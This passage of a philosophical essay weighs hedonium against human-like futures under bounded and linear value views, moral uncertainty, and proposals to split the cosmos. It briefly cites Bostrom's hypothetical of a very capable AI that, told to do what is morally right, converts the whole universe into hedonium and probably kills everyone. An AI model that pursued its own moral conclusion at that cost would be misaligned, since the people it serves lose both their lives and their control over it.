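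Value could also grow without limit but more and more slowly. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside because they share most of the problems of both linear and bounded views. But some of these views rate human-like futures very highly. Suppose the value of a future is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of happy people in it, and hedonium counts as the number of happy people who would have the same total pleasure. Then a universe of 10⁴⁷ people scores 47 and a universe of hedonium scores 50, so the universe of people achieves 94 per cent of the achievable value. Common-sense utopia scores 11, or 22 per cent. If value grew with the square root instead, the universe of people would achieve only 3 per cent. Human-like futures therefore gain a great deal from diminishing returns only if the returns diminish very steeply.

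### A limit on the value of the universe

The most natural bounded view limits the total value of everything that exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this limit makes almost no practical difference. The whole universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range, value increases almost in proportion to the amount of good humanity adds.

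Suppose that aliens have already produced a million units of welfare, and that a universe with *W* units has a value of *W*/(*W* + 1,000,000). If humanity adds 1 unit by creating people, the value rises by 0.00000025. If it adds 1,000 units by making hedonium, the value rises by about 0.00025. Creating people therefore adds only about 0.1 per cent of the value humanity could have added, as it would if value were linear in welfare.

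This argument needs the curve to bend slowly compared with what humanity adds, which a large universe doesn't guarantee. Suppose the value is 1 − *e*<sup>−*W*/*M*</sup> instead, where *M* sets how quickly it approaches the limit. If aliens have produced *B* units and humanity adds *x*, the increase is

$$e^{-B/M}\left(1-e^{-x/M}\right)$$

The part that depends on the aliens is the same for people and for hedonium, so it doesn't affect the share. If *M* is small compared with what a universe of people would add, that universe captures nearly all the value humanity could still contribute. But if aliens had already produced much more than *M*, the universe would be so close to its limit that hardly anything humanity did would matter, and few people who value a human-like future would want to defend it on those grounds.

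If humanity is alone in a finite universe, *B* is zero, and the limit applies directly to the value of what humanity does. So someone with this kind of bounded view has to know whether aliens exist before she can say how much value is lost by choosing people over hedonium.

### A limit on humanity's contribution

Alternatively, the limit might apply only to the difference that humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. Suppose a contribution of *x* is worth *x*/(*x* + *h*), where *h* is the contribution that gets halfway to the limit. If a universe of people contributes *x* and a universe of hedonium *kx*, the people's share of achievable value is

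$$\frac{x/(x+h)}{kx/(kx+h)}=\frac{kx+h}{k(x+h)}$$

The table gives *h* in common-sense utopias, assuming that the universe of people has one such utopia around each of 10²² stars and that *k* is 1,000.

| Contribution that gets halfway to the limit (*h*) | Common-sense utopia | Universe of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 10²¹ | almost 0% | 91% |
| 10²² | almost 0% | 50% |
| 10²⁴ | almost 0% | 1.1% |
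| 10²⁷ | almost 0% | 0.1% |

A universe of people is mostly great if people alone could reach about half the limit on value. In that case, it hardly matters how much more efficient hedonium is, because a civilisation with energy to spare can use it inefficiently and still reach that level. Common-sense utopia is also mostly great only if the limit is low enough for a single star system to get halfway.

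Views of this kind have a serious problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill describe as a violation of stochastic dominance. For example, suppose there is an equal chance that aliens have filled one galaxy with happy lives or none. Humanity can choose a plan that fills one galaxy in either case, or a riskier plan that fills two galaxies if the aliens filled none but only a tenth of a galaxy if they filled one.

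The safe plan gives the universe an equal chance of 1 or 2 happy galaxies, and the risky plan gives it an equal chance of 1.1 or 2, so the risky plan is better for the universe. But if *h* is one galaxy, the expected value of humanity's contribution is 0.5 under the safe plan and about 0.38 under the risky one. Someone who cares about humanity's contribution would therefore choose the safe plan, even though it is worse for the universe.

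### One star system of suffering

A future will probably contain bad things as well as good ones, and a bounded view has to combine them somehow. We can apply the limit to the goods *g* and the bads *b* separately, or subtract the bads first and apply the limit to the result:

$$V_{\text{separate}}=v(g)-v(b)\qquad\qquad V_{\text{joint}}=v(g-b)$$

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and no bad. With *v*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), if we apply *v* to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the mixed future scores 0.41 and the purely good one 0.83. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying *v*, the mixed future scores 0.90 and ranks above the purely good one, which still scores 0.83.

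If goods and bads are summed separately, a tiny proportion of suffering can keep an enormous future from being mostly great. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 0.5, exactly half the limit on goods, and bads have a matching limit. A civilisation spreads to all 10²² stars and uses them well, except for one star system that is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The goods are worth almost 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so the future just fails to be mostly great. That one system contains as much suffering as a hundred billion very unhappy people, which would be five people per galaxy if spread evenly.

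Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the whole world spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things, although their figure of $400 trillion for global wealth gives about four millionths of a cent. Less suffering would be enough if suffering counts for more than happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) personally estimates that suffering should get 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness under moral uncertainty. At 10 times, one very unhappy person for every two galaxies would be enough.

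This has an odd consequence for human-like minds. Suppose that common-sense utopia contains a thousandth as much suffering as happiness, and that the civilisation copies it around more and more stars. The table shows the total value if the disvalue of bads is limited in the same way as the value of goods, and if it is unlimited.

| Number of utopias | Bads limited | Bads unlimited |
|---|---|---|
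| 1 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 32 | 0.939 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.499 | −0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | −999 |

About thirty of these utopias make a near-best future. A million of them are worth almost nothing, or are far worse than extinction, even though everyone in them is just as happy as in the thirty. On this view, a civilisation that wanted human-like minds should either stay small or remove the last of the suffering before expanding.

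Apart from its efficiency, hedonium has the advantage of containing no suffering. Pearce's gradients of bliss share this advantage if even the worst moments are good. People with ordinary moods don't, at least if every bad moment counts as a bad. On that assumption, a universe of them would be mostly great only if they suffered, on average, for less than a trillionth of a second in a hundred-year life.

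We might avoid this by first adding up the good and bad within each life and then counting only lives that are bad overall. The result would then depend on whether the basic unit is a moment, a life or something larger, which one reader of the essay thought made separate sums quite implausible. It isn't clear why a headache in a happy life should count against the universe if the unit is a moment but not if it is a life.

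### Subtracting the bads first

When happiness and suffering are added into a single total, a little suffering does no great harm. If the limit on value is low enough for common-sense utopia to get halfway, a universe of people comes very close to the limit even when much of its happiness only offsets suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, of the views they consider, only this kind makes mostly-great futures easy to reach, and they regard it as a narrow and rather implausible exception.

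One reason is what they call "scale tipping". If a future contains a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of happiness to make the total value zero, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes that future mostly great. It seems absurd that one star system could make so much difference while the million galaxies of suffering remain.

Joint sums can also make extinction look attractive if bads have no lower limit. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. A 1-in-10,000 chance of the worst would then cancel out an almost certain best feasible future. They note an exception, since aliens might settle our part of the universe if we didn't, and might do worse with it.

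A reader proposed avoiding scale tipping by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. One more happy star system would then barely change either factor. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had suggested a view of this type, and agreed that it solves the problem. But he objected that the view would still have to apply only to humanity's contribution, and would probably still make near-term extinction look good.

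On this proposal, once both populations are large enough, hedonium gains almost nothing from running more minds on the same energy, but its more intense pleasure still counts in full. If hedonium feels a hundred times as good as an ordinary human-like mind does, a universe of ordinary people has 1 per cent of the value of a universe of hedonium. A universe of improved people who average half of hedonium's intensity has 50 per cent, which makes it mostly great, however much extra energy their minds need.

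### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. In one example, the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.02. If the 0.03 represents the kind of minds in the future, the product can't exceed 0.03 even if every other factor is perfect. *The case for trying to make good futures better* similarly argues that a near-best future requires the right answer to every important moral question.

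The main version of the model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each averages a half, so the average value of a future is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5\approx 0.03$$

A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th is worth 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future here, but their own definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is worth about 0.64. The choice affects whether the moral view counts as "fussy". They call a view fussy if mostly-great futures would be very unlikely (say, a chance of less than 1 per cent) in a world where people survive but try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. In the model, the chance of a mostly-great future is about 1.6 per cent if the best feasible future is worth 0.48, and about 0.6 per cent if it is worth 0.64.

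The assumption that the factors are independent matters even more. A society that thinks carefully about one moral question probably thinks carefully about others too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth 0.17 and about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great, even though each factor's average would be unchanged. MacAskill makes the same point about correlation elsewhere in the series.

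But some factors may trade off against each other, since a mind that uses more of its computation for pleasure has less left for friendship and knowledge. If one factor is *x* and another is always 1 − *x*, their product averages 1/6, compared with 1/4 if they are independent. So the choice between hedonium and human-like minds may be harder to get right than the model implies.

There is also little reason to think that each factor is equally likely to take any value. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. If so, the factor for the kind of minds should usually be close to zero, and the model overestimates it. But a rich and peaceful society might reliably do well on freedom. If all five factors fell between 0.8 and 1, the average future would be worth 0.59, and about 95 per cent of futures would be mostly great. The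 model illustrates how a single flaw could ruin a future, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

One critic also points out that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a negative value, so it can't represent a future worse than extinction, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because the product of two negative factors is positive.

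Another critic argued that if a future's value is this fragile, fixing one factor achieves little, because the others will still be wrong. MacAskill replied that this is true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five. If a civilisation got the kind of minds exactly right and left the other four factors to chance, the average value would be 1/16, or about 6 per cent. With 99 other factors left to chance, it would be almost zero.

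### Averaging over moral views

Someone who is unsure how value grows with resources might want to average over the possibilities. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three utilitarian views, each given a probability of one third. One is unbounded in both directions, one has upper and lower limits, and one has only an upper limit. The table shows their values for four futures, with a row added for a universe of people, assuming that *k* is 1,000 and that both bounded views use joint sums.

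| Future | Unbounded | Limited above and below | Limited above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universe of people | 0.001 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average for common-sense utopia is

$$\frac{0.0001+0.8+0.8}{3}\approx 0.53$$

The essay then gives this as 54 per cent, apparently by mistake. On this calculation, common-sense utopia counts as mostly great. A universe of people averages 0.67, and would still do so if hedonium were a million times as good per joule, because people already count for almost nothing on the unbounded view and the difference doesn't affect the result on the other two views.

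These averages assume that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. The views themselves don't require this, because each specifies only how the differences between futures compare with one another, not how its unit of value compares with another view's. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 is one way to choose a common unit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several others.

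We could assume that the difference in value between the worst and best feasible futures is the same on every view, or that the difference between the worst and extinction is the same. We could also scale each view so that its values have the same standard deviation over some range of possible futures. The remaining method compares the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit treat suffering in the same way, so perhaps the worst feasible future is equally bad on both. The two bounded views treat happiness in the same way, so perhaps the best feasible future is equally good on both. Together, these assumptions make the best feasible future 10,000 times as valuable on the unbounded view as on either bounded view.

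| What the views agree on | Common-sense utopia | Universe of people |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Spread of values | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

The row for spread depends on which futures we include. For that row, we assume a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 79 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 1 per cent chance of a best feasible future. The other rows follow from the figures in the previous table.

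Suppose a civilisation can choose between a universe of people for certain and a gamble with a 45 per cent chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. It should choose the universe of people under the first three methods and the gamble under the other two, even though its confidence in each moral view is the same under all five.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find similar reversals when they compare a safe option with a risky one. The safe option gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of eutopia (a near-best future) and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The risky option gives a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If the distance from extinction to the best future is the same on every view, the risky option is far worse than extinction. If we instead equalise the views' spread, the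 safe option is slightly better than the risky one. If we use pairwise comparisons, the risky option is much better.

They reject methods that treat the distance between two extreme futures as equal across moral views, because these methods make moral weights depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using these methods would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices about familiar things, just because the best possible future had turned out to be much better. This seems absurd. MacAskill has since said that treating the distance from 0 to 1 as equal across views looks natural only because of the notation.

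Their other methods give the unbounded view more influence over how good the best futures are, which lowers the value of people relative to hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a possible reply. Before knowing what the world was like, someone with an unbounded view would want most of her influence in worlds where she could create far more value than is possible here, perhaps an infinite amount, so she might accept very little influence in this one. They call comparisons between theories "very thorny" and don't argue for a strong conclusion.

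### Wonderful futures with scores near zero

All these shares depend on defining value by gambles against extinction, which works only for moral views that meet certain conditions. For instance, any two futures must be comparable, and for every future between extinction and the best future, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good. If someone thinks the goods in a human life can't be compared with the pleasure in hedonium, her view fails the first condition, so the share of achievable value in a human-like future is undefined on her view.

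The definition also has a surprising implication for people who accept it. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.6, we should hope for a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Most people would hope for the guarantee. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this makes their conclusion far from obvious, but think that most people's intuition is probably mistaken. They add that hoping for a gamble doesn't commit anyone to taking it, because it might be wrong to risk other people's lives.

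A critic could reply that people's reluctance to gamble is evidence about the value of the guaranteed future, or that the method confuses the value of a future with attitudes to risk. If our intuitions about gambles are unreliable, it isn't clear why we should use gambles to define value. A defender can answer that the definition only gives the numbers their meaning, and that the numbers come from a moral theory. That seems right, but then a low score for common-sense utopia is only as convincing as the theory that produced it.

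Scores near zero can also make a wonderful future sound worthless. Moorhouse himself warned a reader that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value might seem barren or hollow, even though all the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real.

Using extinction as the zero point causes a smaller problem. Another reader pointed out that a violent extinction would be worse than nothing, while a pleasant decline over a billion years would have a lot of value. MacAskill agreed that the essay should at least have specified near-term extinction, and that an outcome worth exactly zero would need a much more precise description.

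The top of the scale depends on what people are likely to do. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* says MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. His later series uses an illustrative figure of less than 10 per cent, which is close to his view. Even if very few possible futures are nearly the best, people may reach one by aiming for it, just as engineers build many aeroplanes although very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

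However, people's share could be much higher than 1/*k* if hardly anybody aims for hedonium. A reader asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01 per cent of futures, which score above 1 on the scale. A universe of hedonium might be one of them. If its chance is less than 1 in 10,000, the best feasible future may be much more ordinary, possibly a universe of people. In that case, people would have a share of 1 even on a linear view, and hedonium would have a share of 1,000.

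## Dividing the universe between hedonium and human-like minds

A civilisation with 20 billion galaxies could keep some for people and turn the rest into hedonium. Several of the writers who take hedonium most seriously have proposed something like this.

### Preserves and islands

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling a very capable AI to do whatever is morally right. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the AI might convert the whole accessible universe into hedonium, which would probably kill everyone. Bostrom would rather it convert "everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where people and animals could thrive for billions of years. By his count, that would leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium. If there were only 20 billion accessible galaxies, the preserve would be a larger share but still a minute one.

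Pearce, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, describes a similar compromise, which he considers inelegant in theory but effective in practice. The utilitronium shockwave would start outside the inhabited region and leave an island, or an archipelago, of minds with gradients of bliss. In a post collected in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he tentatively draws the boundary around the Local Supercluster. Going by the star counts from Bostrom and from Moorhouse and MacAskill, that region holds about a billionth of the reachable stars. Pearce hopes classical utilitarians would accept this because they would get nearly everything they want. Negative utilitarians wouldn't object as long as nobody suffered, and most preference utilitarians wouldn't care what happened to uninhabited matter.

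In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) defend the general idea of preserving Earth and its surroundings and optimising everything else. They leave open where the boundary should go and what the optimisers should aim for. The optimised region could be divided into slices, one for each moral theory. It could also have holes around any other inhabited planets, a pattern they call "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese".

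Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. Super-beneficiaries needn't be hedonium, but hedonium would be the extreme case for a hedonist. They estimate that C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B for a total utilitarian, and may be more than 90 per cent as good as A from an ordinary human perspective. C leaves humans much more than Bostrom's preserve does, since 0.01 per cent of 20 billion galaxies is two million.

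### Who gains from a split

Whether a small preserve of human-like minds is enough depends on how much more the people who want it would value a larger one. The table compares three people: a hedonist who values pleasure linearly, someone with a bounded view who wants human-like minds and is 99 per cent satisfied by one galaxy of them, and someone who values human-like minds linearly. It assumes that hedonium produces 1,000 times as much pleasure per joule as human-like minds do, and that only the hedonist values hedonium.

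| Future | Linear in pleasure | Bounded, wants people | Linear in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People everywhere | 0.001 | almost 1 | 1 |
| Hedonium everywhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedonium, with one galaxy of people | almost 1 | 0.99 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Hedonium, with 0.01% for people | 0.9999 | almost 1 | 0.0001 |
| Half each | 0.5 | almost 1 | 0.5 |

The hedonist and the person with the bounded view can both get nearly everything they want by agreeing to reserve one galaxy for people and fill the rest of the universe with hedonium. If they fought instead, with an equal chance of people everywhere or hedonium everywhere, each could expect only about half of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom recommend C for this kind of reason, and also as a hedge against moral error.

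Someone who values the future in proportion to the number of people in it should refuse the preserve, because it offers a twenty-billionth of what she wants, while a fight offers an even chance of all of it. She and the hedonist can still divide the galaxies equally. Ignoring the small value the hedonist places on people's pleasure, each would then get half of what they want, which is worth no more to them than an even chance of all of it. An equal division is therefore better than a fight only because it saves the resources the fight would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each gains a tenth of the total in expectation by avoiding it.

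The preserve also works as a hedge only for someone with a bounded view. Baum and Owe point out that an attempt to optimise the cosmos might fail and fill it with something worthless, in which case the preserve would still have value. But on a linear view, where people matter in proportion to their number, one galaxy out of 20 billion saves almost nothing. Someone with that view who is unsure about hedonium would maximise expected value by devoting every galaxy to whichever design they expect to produce more value.

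The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a different objection in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that anyone who places great weight on morality could choose it if hedonistic utilitarianism were true. The rest of the universe is the same with or without the preserve, so the only question is what to do with the Milky Way, where the choice might be between 10²⁴ thriving beings and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. A murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that over seven billion people are still alive, and Häggström thinks Bostrom's talk of a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" may be just as misguided.

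This seems right for a hedonist with a linear view who can decide alone what happens, since she would lose a galaxy of hedonium and get nothing in return. If she needs other people's agreement, the fraction matters a great deal, because she should give up a galaxy whenever doing so raises her chance of getting the others by more than one in 20 billion. Häggström's argument also assumes that value adds up galaxy by galaxy. If the value of the whole universe has a limit, the value of the last galaxy depends on what happens elsewhere.

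### A design that serves both

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes two ways in which people with linear views could still gain from trade. One is that they might value different resources. For example, one group might want star systems with rocky planets in the habitable zone, or resources close to home, while another doesn't care which stars it gets. Suppose the nearer half of the galaxies is worth 75 per cent of the total to those who want people, while hedonists value both halves equally. If the hedonists take the far half, they get 0.5 of the total value by their own measure and the other side gets 0.75 by theirs, which adds up to 1.25.

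The other way is a "hybrid good", which both sides value. If hedonists care about bliss and others care mainly about wisdom, they might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. To see how good such a design would have to be, let *a* be the pleasure it yields per joule as a fraction of hedonium's, and *b* what it yields of the other side's goods as a fraction of the best human-like minds. A split that gives hedonists a share *s* leaves 1 − *s* for the other side, so the hybrid is better for both than some split if

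$$a+b>1$$

To be better for both than an equal split, it needs *a* and *b* both above a half.

Attaching a blissful circuit to a person's computer wouldn't achieve this. The energy that runs the circuit doesn't run the person, so *a* and *b* still add up to one, and the result is a split on a smaller scale. In a real hybrid, the same computation has to count twice, so the pleasure must lie in the thinking, the friendship or the discovery.

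The more machinery pleasure needs, the easier it is to find a hybrid that both sides prefer to an equal split. Suppose a tenth of a human-like mind's computation produces feeling, and pleasure also needs half of the rest. Hedonium then uses 55 per cent as much computation as a person. If people can be equally blissful without losing anything that the other side values, *a* is 0.55 and *b* is 1, so both sides prefer blissful people to an equal split. But *k* is then only 1.8, and the hedonist already regarded a universe of such people as mostly great. If *k* is 1,000, *a* is 0.001 for a universe of people, and the hybrid would have to be some other kind of mind that kept most of what people value in a human life while using almost none of the machinery.

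Forethought doubts that hybrids will help much when each side's best use of resources is very specific. Agreement on general principles may not help either. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is most pleasant may have less to offer each other than a hedonist and an environmentalist do, because each hedonist wants all the energy for the experience she favors.

### Bargains and threats

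These bargains are possible only if some people want hedonium and have something to offer for it. Forethought compares such people to a collector who owns a small fraction of the world's wealth but gets most of its Julius Caesar coins, because he values them more than most of their owners do. A minority that cares about distant galaxies might similarly buy most of them from people who don't. This requires power to be spread widely enough for the minority to have some, and rules that let it use what it buys, since a majority that saw no point in hedonium might ban it.

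Forethought thinks that advanced AI could remove some of today's obstacles to trade by making contracts that nobody can break and finding deals that people would otherwise miss. It could also make people so rich that they satisfy their ordinary wants, and they might then spend nearly all of any further wealth on whatever they can never have enough of. Those remaining wants need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of the income their wealth could produce, which suggests that getting richer doesn't reliably make people altruistic. A hedonist's rivals for the distant galaxies may be collectors who want all of them, rather than easygoing people who would be happy with one.

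The main weakness of dividing the universe is that some groups could threaten others. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world is probably worse by his values than if Alice had never existed. For hedonists, the obvious threat is the creation of dolorium, matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible.

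Suppose a hedonist controls 99 per cent of all resources, and an extortionist controls the other 1 per cent and threatens to turn it into dolorium. If a joule of dolorium is *w* times as bad as a joule of hedonium is good, the hedonist would consider the threat being carried out as bad as losing a fraction 0.01*w* of all resources, so she would be better off handing over anything less than that. She would give up as much as 1 per cent of all resources if *w* = 1, 10 per cent if *w* = 10, and 50 per cent if *w* = 50. She could adopt a policy of never giving in, which would remove most of the reason to threaten her, but she would then have to accept the dolorium if someone threatened her anyway.

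People with good values may also be less willing to make threats of their own, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought concludes that if executed threats use up even a small but meaningful share of resources, a mostly-great future looks likely only on bounded views that add goods and bads together and don't weigh bads very heavily. If people can prevent such threats, trade should be enough for a mostly-great future on all the bounded views it considers, and only linear views remain a problem. But it isn't obvious that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Forethought also says it hasn't looked into threats in much depth, and that public writing on them is scarce, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

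Even after everyone has agreed to a preserve, super-beneficiaries who vastly outnumber humans might decide that the humans' share would do more good elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement, but they ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent. With hedonium, the danger could come from whoever maintains it, because hedonium itself would never want to invade the preserve.

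### People who wouldn't shrug

Pearce expects that most people who reject hedonium for themselves would be indifferent to it elsewhere. He thinks they would most likely shrug if asked whether an anonymous rock on the far side of the Moon could become utilitronium. But indifference to one rock is weak evidence of indifference to billions of galaxies, because even a very slight objection could add up. If each galaxy of hedonium is a billionth as bad as the preserve is good, then 20 billion of them are 20 times as bad as the preserve is good.

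Thinking that hedonium is worthless isn't enough to produce this result. Someone with a bounded view can regard a universe full of it as a harmless waste, as long as she gets her galaxy. Someone with a linear view of people will see it as an enormous missed opportunity, but no worse than leaving the galaxies empty. The preserve fails even for an easily satisfied person if she thinks that converting the stars is bad in itself.

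Some environmental philosophers come close to this. According to Baum and Owe, these philosophers hold that natural processes have moral value even where nothing is alive, because those processes created everything in the universe, including us. Some add that it is parochial to impose values from Earth on other worlds. On this view, converting a lifeless galaxy destroys something of value, and a preserve around the Milky Way doesn't make up for that loss, just as a national park doesn't make up for clearing every other forest.

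Baum and Owe find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good, and conclude that turning dead planets into Earths, or into something of greater value, clearly would be. This is a strong argument for spreading life but a weaker one for hedonium. Earth seems better than Mars because of its living things and their variety, and hedonium might have neither. Someone could therefore welcome the creation of many new Earths and still be appalled by a hedonium shockwave.

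A bargain might still be possible if the objectors would accept fewer converted galaxies or a larger preserve. But a hedonist with a linear view loses as much value from each additional galaxy left alone as from the first, so she would be unwilling to leave many. The objectors also have a reason to offer hedonists something in return for not building hedonium, which gives people who don't care about pleasure a reason to pretend they do.

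### If nobody agrees

Without a bargain, the galaxies may go to whoever reaches them first. To consider whether people with good aims would lose such a race, Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians fill star systems with people who have rich and happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible.

He argues that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well. They can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start to create happy people. Their self-replicating probes would need extra instructions, but each probe already has to carry an AI, maps of the sky and extensive technical information. The extra data might add a billionth to what it stores and slow it down by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the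 Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. If there were always new galaxies to reach, the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one, even with so small an advantage. But the expansion of the universe puts all but a finite number of galaxies out of reach, so expansion into new galaxies would end before the difference in speed mattered.

One commenter agreed that this could work, but only for a civilisation with the foresight and self-control to compete as hard as its rivals at first. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding it in a person. He also expects error-correcting codes to stop the probes' instructions from mutating over many generations.

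Pearce asked in the comments who would win if the Eudaimonians faced classical utilitarians who launched a utilitronium shockwave. He thought the shockwave might be technically easier than what he called messy Eudaimonian scenarios. Another commenter suggested that rich, happy lives are more complex to specify than hedonium and so take more resources to create. Shulman's argument seems to address both points, at least as far as speed is concerned. Even if the instructions for a society take a thousand times as much storage as those for hedonium, they could still be a tiny part of what a probe carries. Each side's share of the universe would then depend on when and where it started, and hedonium's efficiency would affect only what each side did with its share.

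The need for defence might favour hedonium. If rivals can seize settled galaxies, a civilisation has to guard its territory for as long as it wants to use it. Hedonium could probably use up energy faster than societies that want a long history, so less would be lost if someone eventually took what was left.

### Waiting

The probes could set off before anyone had decided what they should build. Shulman notes that they could carry instructions to obey later orders, which would travel behind the frontier. A civilisation could therefore claim the galaxies first and choose between hedonium and people later. Baum and Owe mention two proposals for a delay, a "long reflection" led by humans and an "AI nanny" that guides the process, but leave it to others to assess the merits of waiting.

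Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost to delay makes waiting sound terribly expensive, but as a share of what is possible the cost is tiny. If stars shine for ten billion years, roughly the lifetime of the Sun, a thousand years of unused starlight is a ten-millionth of the total. Suppose that one design is far better than the other and that a thousand years of reflection would raise the chance of choosing it from 50 to 51 per cent. The improvement is worth about 100,000 times the lost starlight. (If the civilisation delays the probes as well, it also loses some galaxies to the expansion of the universe.)

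The larger expected losses come from what could go wrong during the wait. If there is even a 1-in-10,000 chance that waiting a thousand years lets someone seize control or start a catastrophic war, the expected loss is a thousand times the loss of starlight. People may also still disagree after waiting. Forethought compares moral reflection to people walking from the same place in slightly different directions. They will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

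Reflection could also make a bargain harder. Most people today would probably be delighted with a share of one galaxy. After centuries of growing richer and thinking about ethics, more people might have linear views, and no preserve would satisfy those people. This is a reason to agree early on who gets which galaxies and let each group decide later what to do with its own. But those in power at the time would set the shares, and anyone whose interests they overlooked, perhaps including digital minds, could be left without a share.
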